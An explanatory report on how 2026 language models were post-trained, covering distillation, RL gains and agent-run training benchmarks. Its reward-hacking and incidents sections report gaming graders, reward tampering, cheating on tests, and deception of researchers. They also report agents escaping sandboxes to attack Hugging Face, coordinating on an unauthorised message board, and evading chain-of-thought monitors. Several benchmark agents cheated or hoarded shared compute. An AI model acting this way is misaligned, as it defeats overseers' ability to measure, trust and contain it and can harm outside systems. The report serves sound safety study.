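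### From one model to the next

#### Training on a predecessor's solutions

In the simplest successor loop, one model imitates another's successful attempts. In 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models this way, on about 800,000 examples selected with R1's help. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that this worked better than training small models directly with RL.

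Xiaomi did the same with MiMo-V2.6 and then added RL, which makes it possible to compare the two steps. The student was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion parameters. Xiaomi first trained it on data generated by MiMo, amounting to 77.4 billion tokens, then ran RL separately for each kind of task. Some of the scores were:

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
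| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, longer software tasks | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work in a command line | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench, work across business applications | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench, professional workflows | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |

On the seven public tests that Xiaomi reports, imitation added an average of 12 points and RL added another six. Imitation therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement, although RL contributed more on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The student still ended up far behind its teacher, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scoring 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 compared with the teacher's 89.9%. Imitation of this kind spreads existing ability to cheaper models, which is easier than producing a stronger model.

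To build a stronger successor, developers can add self-generated data to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Researchers tested a small version of this in May 2026. They had a model write several correct solutions to each training question, using different approaches described by the mathematician George Pólya, and fine-tuned it on the results. After RL, models prepared this way did consistently better on mathematics tests, and also improved on code generation and reasoning about stories. The researchers' explanation is that a model that already knows several approaches can learn to combine them during RL. This fits the earlier evidence that RL needs varied attempts.

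Xiaomi also prepared MiMo-V2.6 for RL by mid-training it on a large collection of agents' attempts at coding, research and other tasks. Xiaomi doesn't say which models produced these attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much MiMo-V2.6's predecessors contributed to it.

#### Merging specialists

A single RL run on many kinds of task can be hard to manage, because the tasks take different amounts of time and may pull the model in different directions. For V4, DeepSeek instead trained separate specialists with RL, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and combined them through on-policy distillation. The method works like self-distillation, but with the specialists as teachers. The loss is

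$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The loss is large when the student favours tokens that the specialist considers unlikely. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the specialist gives it 1%, that token alone adds $0.5\times\ln 50$, or about 2, to the divergence.

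DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for V4 and over 40 for V4.1-Flash. The specialists can come from different stages of development and can differ in architecture from the student, so a new kind of model can learn an old specialist's skills. Moonshot AI took a similar approach with *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to a third party's research notes, the company merged nine specialists, each trained with RL for a particular field and amount of reasoning.

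DeepSeek also runs RL with different harnesses or settings, merges the parameters of the resulting models, and starts another run from the merged model. It reports that this brings further gains and makes the model use fewer tokens.

#### Grading the next version

A model can also grade a later version of itself. During RL on office tasks, Xiaomi had a pre-RL copy of MiMo-V2.6 grade the attempts. Keeping the grader fixed makes the scores consistent, and the model in training can't raise its score by making the grader more lenient. But the grader doesn't improve as the model does. Song and colleagues found that errors become harder to spot as the model writing the answers improves, so a fixed grader may eventually miss more of them.

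### How much of the gain comes from RL

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in its pre-training, its architecture and its harness, as well as its RL. Some comparisons hold most of these constant. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, in a statement quoted by SemiAnalysis. The GLM scores below are from gmagazine, an online outlet, and DeepSeek lists the same score for GLM-5.3 in its own comparison. All the scores are for DeepSWE:

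| Comparison | What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro before and after its RL run | RL | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | All of post-training | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at low and maximum effort | Length of reasoning | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in two harnesses | Surrounding software | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the finished MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Potentially everything | 19.0 | 71.9 |

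MiMo's scores are the most informative. The finished model scored 53 points more than its predecessor, but 39 of those points came before the RL run began. RL added 14 points, and a final round of distillation changed the score by less than one. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from pre-training, mid-training, fine-tuning or differences in how Xiaomi ran the tests. Some of it may still have come indirectly from RL, if RL-trained models produced the attempts used in mid-training.

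A better base model cannot explain the large gain of 21 points in the GLM comparison. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version of the command-line test, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. But post-training includes imitation as well as RL, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek says it introduced no new post-training algorithm for V4.1-Flash and credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and environments. That is plausible for post-training, but V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture and about twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, not counting a separate memory component. Before any post-training, its base model scored 79.4% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 69.5% for the older base model. DeepSeek charts scores against RL updates but doesn't give the cost of the run.

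DeepSeek's gains were largest on the kinds of task for which it builds environments. From V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, the score on DeepSWE rose from 54.4% to 74.2%, while the score on the science test GPQA Diamond rose only from 89.9% to 90.9%. GPQA leaves little room for improvement, but the score on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, also rose by only 1.3 points. This supports Ord's suspicion that RL's gains are narrow, although DeepSeek says that performance on knowledge-intensive tests depends largely on pre-training.

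Cursor, which makes a code editor, exploits this narrowness. It continued pre-training an existing general-purpose model, then ran RL on tasks that closely matched its product. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the result to scale combined with that close match.

DeepSeek's scores in mathematics and competitive programming also improved. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, its score rose from 58.6% to 65.6%. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 3289 to 3471, above that of the much larger V4-Pro. These results show what a current model can do, but they don't settle whether RL adds new abilities.

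#### Longer reasoning

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100. During RL, DeepSeek penalised long reasoning more heavily at lower settings, so the model learned to adjust the length of its reasoning. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and its DeepSWE score by 8.2 points. Overall, the change took about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

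Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole improvement over V4-Flash. Even at an effort of 25, the new model scored 66.0% on DeepSWE, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash at its maximum effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, the two were almost tied at those effort levels, at 82.4% and 82.7%. The effects of RL and longer reasoning are also hard to separate fully, because RL teaches a model to use the extra length. In Xiaomi's run, token counts generally rose with the scores.

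#### Better harnesses

DeepSeek tested the same model in eight harness configurations with the same tasks and sampling settings. The model's DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%, a difference more than half as large as what MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained from its whole RL run.

The choice of harness can also distort how much a model appears to gain from training. Before Xiaomi trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate MiMo, the model scored from 36.4% to 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of seven harnesses it used. The training raised its score by 27.5 points in the harness where it had done worst, but by only 3.3 in another. Afterward, its scores in all seven harnesses were between 58.5% and 65.3%, so part of what the model learned was how to work with unfamiliar software.

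Splitting work among several agents can raise scores further. On selected ProgramBench tasks, which require agents to reconstruct a program, a team of DeepSeek agents succeeded in 30.0% of runs within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It had trained the model for teamwork, so the gain comes partly from RL.

### Work without automatic checks

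RL has begun to improve work that ordinary programs can't grade, usually with a model as the judge. For website design, Xiaomi first wrote criteria for basic quality, then had a model compare the finished pages and reward the clearly better ones. RL raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on Xiaomi's own website test from 64.0 to 72.4, and its score for composing music from 45.7 to 52.5. The website test uses the same kinds of task as the training, so the gain could partly reflect the judge model's preferences.

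JobBench is better evidence because it is a public test, built around the workplace tasks that experts most want to hand over to AI. RL raised the small model's score by 6.9 points. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 62.0% on JobBench, compared with 25.0% for its predecessor, but that difference also reflects every other change between the two models.

Xiaomi couldn't design rewards it considered reliable for some open-ended work. It says results are difficult to check during training in areas such as long game-development projects, scientific research and the control of physical machines. For these open-ended tasks, it trained specialist models on synthetic demonstrations and distilled them into MiMo-V2.6. The model can therefore be useful for scientific research without having learned to do it from graded attempts.

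## Reward hacking, incidents and pauses in frontier training

Suppose a coding task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the program is tested on three lists. A program that sorts properly will pass. A program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers will also pass, although it would fail on a fourth. Both programs score 1, so RL reinforces both equally. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

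Models find more of these flaws under stronger optimisation, partly because a longer run samples more attempts. Xiaomi's RL run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro generated about 750,000 attempts, so a trick used once in every 10,000 would have appeared about 75 times. GRPO then reinforces rare successes heavily. The only success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. More capable models can also find flaws that weaker ones miss, as in the experiments where models learned to game a judge.

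The danger of reward hacking is greatest on tasks that are impossible or far too hard. Honest solutions to easy tasks usually outnumber hacks and receive most of the reinforcement, but only a hack can score on an impossible task, so hacks receive all the reinforcement there. Methods such as dynamic sampling, which discard problems the model always fails, would keep an impossible task if a hack succeeded, because the task would look solvable.

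### Evidence from production training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases from the training of its Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of RL, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

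By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, in some runs. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

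Anthropic then tested how such flaws can affect a model by training one the size of its Opus models on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. It ran the trained model in simulations where another language model generated the computer systems' responses. The trained model attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring in order to cheat. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several public Claude models.

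*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's longer account of the experiment, reports that the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that hackable environments caused the change. But all 80 environments were hackable, whereas most of those in Anthropic's production mix passed its review. The experiment therefore shows the effect that reward hacking can have when there is much more of it than in a normal training run.

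Real incidents are harder to trace to training. Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which appeared in RL attempts but did not become more common as training went on. The recklessness is closer than the biased reasoning to the behaviour the 80 environments produced.

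In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that updated training environments explain the improvement, but it is cautious about applying these results to real systems because the newer models always stated that they were in a simulation before doing harm.

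### How cheating distorts measured progress

Hacking also makes models look more capable than they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. These tasks matter most for judging whether AI can work independently.

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

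| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. Leaving out the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

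METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, while any cheating that METR missed would lead to an overestimate. The way cheating is counted also affects how models rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would put Sol well ahead of Opus.

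METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

Scores during training have the same weakness. A rising reward can mean that the model is solving more tasks or that it has found more flaws in the tests, and developers have to inspect the attempts to tell which.

### The Hugging Face incident

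In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. They could already produce the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

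OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also describes agents that continued the attack because of what they assumed about the scorer, so the two accounts are compatible. In both, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task.

OpenAI also found a possible cause in training. During a run that contributed to the main model involved, complex forms of cheating became more common and were rewarded. Impossible tasks probably made the problem worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

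### Pauses in 2026

The interruptions had different causes:

| Interruption | Main cause | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of RL, February | Reward hacking | Training resumed from an earlier checkpoint |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its environments, April | Reward hacking and faulty environments | Ended after about a month |
| OpenAI pauses RL on models intended for release, announced 18 August | Unauthorised actions and cybersecurity risk | Ended after two weeks |
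| OpenAI holds back its largest planned RL run | The same, plus a need for more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments, reported 31 August | Unauthorised actions and weak containment | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
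| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor behaviour in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

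Astra might have faced a delay even if nothing had gone wrong in July. OpenAI's rules call for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

Anthropic's summer pause was also meant to improve security by giving the company time to add real-time monitoring and harden its isolated environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When Anthropic reported the pause on 31 August, some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

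In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training and had teams of agents test its defences by trying to break out. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than a training run. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's public explanation was milder, saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*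 (2026). OpenAI still released smaller models from the 6.1 generation, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

Reward hacking and unauthorised actions overlap, since an agent may break into a system to cheat, but they need different fixes. A sealed environment keeps an agent away from outside systems, but training can still reward a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Better tests help with that, but they offer no protection if an agent escapes.

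### Costs and repairs

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work but does not estimate how much progress was lost. It says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. In Xiaomi's run, generating attempts took 43.8% of the RL budget, so monitoring at that rate would add about 9% to that budget.

Under the log-sigmoid law, that is a small loss. In the earlier example of a model with an 80% ceiling, accuracy at the midpoint would fall from 50% to about 48.7% if monitoring came out of a fixed budget.

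Responding to these problems also takes staff time. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards. Some of the time spent on repairs still helps progress, because a model trained on faulty tasks may learn to cheat instead of learning the skill.

#### Better tests and hidden checks

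In the sorting example, a hidden fourth list would expose the program with stored answers. But hidden tests work only if developers keep the model from accessing them, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol extract information about hidden tests.

Developers can also reward a model for recognising that a task is impossible. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that do this and that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. Suppose that, in 16 attempts at a broken task, one cheats without being caught and four correctly report the problem. If only the cheating attempt scores 1, its advantage is 3.87. If the four honest reports also score 1, its advantage falls to 1.48, and the reports together receive four times as much reinforcement as it does. But a model could learn to call difficult tasks impossible, much as Mythos Preview learned to add disclaimers when Anthropic rewarded honesty.

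#### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

If a grader penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing it down. Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward and having a separate monitor read it is safer. METR says misbehaviour by OpenAI's models was visible enough to detect partly because OpenAI refused to train against the chain of thought.

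This protection is imperfect. OpenAI reported that monitors are substantially worse at following Astra's chain of thought than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In Anthropic's tests, one set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated.

#### Whether the repairs work

OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to several changes, including more careful and consistent grading during RL.

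That is a large improvement, but METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Outsiders can't tell whether behaviour has improved or is just better hidden without deep access to a company's internal systems. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September also showed that a good result for one model does not guarantee that the next will behave as well.

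The pauses delayed OpenAI and Anthropic by only weeks. The need to check training environments may limit progress for longer. In the spring, Anthropic was already making environments faster than it could vet them, and it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

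## AI agents that train models

People designed the procedure for DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's training runs, and the models supplied attempts, grades or tasks. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, an early step toward letting models decide part of the procedure. SEAL uses RL to teach a model to write its own fine-tuning data and, in some tasks, to choose the training settings.

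In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage and wrote statements that follow from it. Software fine-tuned a copy of the model on those statements, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The statements' score was the accuracy of the copy's answers. The researchers then trained the model to write statements like the highest-scoring ones, much as STaR does with explanations.

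The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning, and 39.7% after fine-tuning on statements it wrote before RL. Fine-tuning on statements it wrote after two rounds of RL raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly better than the 46.3% with statements by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose its learning rate and ways to vary the training examples for visual puzzles. RL raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had selected because the model could solve them with suitable settings.

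SEAL takes a lot of computing time because every score requires a separate round of fine-tuning, which took 30 to 45 seconds. At 30 seconds per score, one machine would take about five years to score as many attempts as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model also got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones one after another. People still chose the passages, the questions and the range of settings.

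### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much more freedom. An agent receives a base model, a test to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. It gets no training data or starter code. The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing, and function calling, in which a model must write a correct request to a piece of software. Each agent faces all 28 combinations of model and test.

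In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's programming, which started at 0% on a sample of HumanEval problems. The agent wrote a filter to keep the test problems out of the training data, then began training on about 203,000 examples. This would have taken almost 15 hours, and the command timed out after nearly six. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, and Gemma scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained it again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%.

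The overall score gives test $i$ a weight proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}}-s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base models' average score and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the average of the developers' own instruction-trained versions. Tests on which ordinary post-training brings small gains therefore count for more. The developers' versions beat the base models by 27.5 points on the 2025 AIME and by 83.5 on function calling, so a point on the AIME is worth about three times as much.

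In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' versions. But the base models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and left out the usual chat format. Opus 4.6's lead over that score came entirely from the function-calling test. On four of the other six tests, including school mathematics and programming, the models it trained did slightly worse than the base models with examples. Much of the agents' early progress therefore came from teaching models to answer in the right form, which was also the main effect of the short RL run that Du and colleagues examined.

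Agents can still beat a model's developer on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent could train the model for that one test, while Google had to produce a model for general use.

Every agent relied mainly on imitating existing examples. Only Claude models used GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, and always after imitation. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Ten hours on one processor leaves little time for RL, so these choices may reflect the compute limit as much as the agents' ability.

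#### Newer scores and cheating

Agents have improved since March. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list several official scores from version 1.1 of the test:

| Agent or reference | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Original | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 17.1% |
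| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | 33.8% |
| Developers' instruction-trained models | Original | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 covered 36% of the distance from the base models to the developers' versions, and Opus 4.8 covered 60%. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports in its abstract a raw score of 27.9% for the best agent, which falls between these two results when converted to the same scale. Scores are clearly rising, although the change of version makes exact comparisons unreliable.

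Cheating was one reason for the new version. In the original, a language model audited each run, and runs that broke the rules received the base model's score. The auditor flagged 23 violations by five of the newly tested agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 violations in 84 runs. In one, it copied programming problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own.

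Some violations look more like lapses. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, it used the API for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then. The same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test because the public dataset labels the test questions "train".

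The benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make reward hacking harder. Version 1.2, from September, has a separate judge for improper API use. The rules still let an agent run a larger model locally and train on its answers. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in ten runs, mostly on health advice and writing, and scored 36.4% overall. This is a reasonable way to train a small model, but it shows little about how the agent would improve a model that has no better teacher.

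### RSI Arena

A developer usually wants a model that is good at many things, and can't optimise for a single known test. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told ten AI agents to train the strongest model they could, without naming a test. All the agents started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about three billion for each token. Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for calls to its own underlying model. The agents shared a cluster of 64 processors and had to queue to use it.

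Huang and colleagues compared the results with NVIDIA's own post-trained version of the model. For each test $b$, they calculated

$$g_b=100\cdot\frac{s_b(\text{agent's model})-s_b(\text{base})}{s_b(\text{NVIDIA's model})-s_b(\text{base})}.$$

If the base model scored 20% on a test, NVIDIA's version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent would have closed 75% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. A model's overall progress is the median of this percentage over the 12 capability tests on which NVIDIA's version outscored the base model by more than ten points.

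People also compared the models without knowing which was which, at the COLM 2026 conference and online. They asked their own questions, read two answers and voted. A rating difference of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the votes. The ratings below control for the length and formatting of answers, since people tend to prefer long answers with lists and bold text:

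| Agent | GPU-hours used | Median share of gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
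| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| NVIDIA's own version | | 100% | 1,094 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, a considerable achievement given that the base model didn't stop writing when its answer was complete. In the human ratings, Astra's model tied with NVIDIA's after an adjustment for style, but trailed it by 21 points without the adjustment. NVIDIA's model answered with its reasoning mode switched off, so the agents did not have to match everything NVIDIA had trained it to do. On the 2026 AIME, Muse Spark's model scored 66.7% and NVIDIA's scored 21.7%, because Muse Spark had trained its model on long reasoning.

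Even so, the Muse-trained model came eighth of ten in the human ratings. Its reasoning sometimes used up the space for an answer. Across the ten models, test scores and human ratings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73 before the adjustment for style, but AIME scores were almost unrelated to what people preferred.

#### Known recipes and practical problems

The agents used already published methods. All ten trained their models to imitate public examples, and six then used preference methods such as DPO. Some also generated their own data. GLM-5.3 sampled answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones, as in STaR. MiMo-V2.6-Pro wrote 5,553 instruction-following examples and checked each one with code.

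Much of the work was engineering. GLM-5.3 hit memory errors with standard training software, abandoned it after seven hours and wrote a replacement that ran about seven times as fast. Astra twice found test questions in its public training data, removed them and restarted training from the base model. Unlike in PostTrainBench, the researchers found no agent that had trained on a test set. The agents were not told which tests would count towards their scores, and the software blocked their access to API keys.

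Some agents also delayed other agents' jobs by reserving far more memory than they needed, which left processors idle. Huang and colleagues had to limit each job to 64 gigabytes of memory per processor. One minute later, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs to request two processors instead of one, so it could reserve even more memory than before.

More computing power did not bring better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred the model it trained to two that had taken about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Several agents had more compute than they could use well, but the results don't show that compute is useless, because the agents differed in ability and each ran only once.

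#### A second round with people's votes

Each agent then received the questions, answers and votes from its model's 213 to 276 comparisons and had three more days to improve the model. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's model in the style-adjusted human ratings. The median gain was 28 points, which would raise a 50% chance of winning a comparison to 54%.

The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points, by far the most, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and rewrote its instructions and training data accordingly. But Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so some agents fixed more substantial problems.

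Test scores changed much less. The median gain was two percentage points of the gap to NVIDIA's model. Astra's model rose from 76% to 87%, mainly because it followed precise instructions better. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but fell from 57% to 39% on the tests, partly because it often left out the line that the scoring software reads.

People still preferred NVIDIA's model when the ratings took no account of style. NVIDIA's model won 39 of 65 extra direct comparisons with Astra's model and lost 18. The second round had no control group that received the extra time without the votes, so it is hard to say how much the feedback helped.

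#### Safety

The instructions didn't mention safety, and the results varied widely. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. The base model scored 16.9, and the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. These three refused 54% to 64% of the harmful requests, compared with 99% for NVIDIA's model.

In the second round, the MiniMax-trained model became much less safe, with its score on this test rising from 2.6 to 24.5, even as its human rating improved. Three other models also changed substantially, but they became safer. DeepSeek's agent, for example, cut its model's score from 12.2 to 1.2. The agents could evidently train a model to refuse harmful requests, but they did not reliably do so when told to make the strongest possible model.

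### Training models to train models

The agents in RSI Arena used whatever they already knew about post-training. To study whether agents could be taught to post-train models, Gao and colleagues built RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 tasks in which an agent has to improve a small model on a given dataset.

Software first searched three years of conference papers and an evaluation platform for suitable datasets. Agents then found the data, installed the necessary programs and checked that the tests ran. A useful task had to separate weaker models from stronger ones, so the researchers required a gap of at least ten points between the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base and GPT-5-mini. They also dropped tasks on which both models scored very high or very low.

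Frontier models attempted the tasks, with up to five hours for each. The researchers discarded sessions that involved cheating or common mistakes, such as changing the recipe repeatedly without looking at what had gone wrong. They also discarded sessions that had not improved the small model. They then trained two Qwen models to imitate the 324 sessions that were left. The results on PostTrainBench were:

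| Model | Before | After | Combinations with an improved model, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7% | 16.5% | 1 before, 15 after |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 11 before, 26 after |

In the same setting, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 29.5%, so a fairly small open model had caught up with much larger ones on this task. Using both filters worked better than using either alone. On a shorter version of the test, the larger model scored 53.3% after training on sessions that had passed both filters, 30.7% when the researchers filtered only for good behaviour, and 26.1% when they filtered only for good results.

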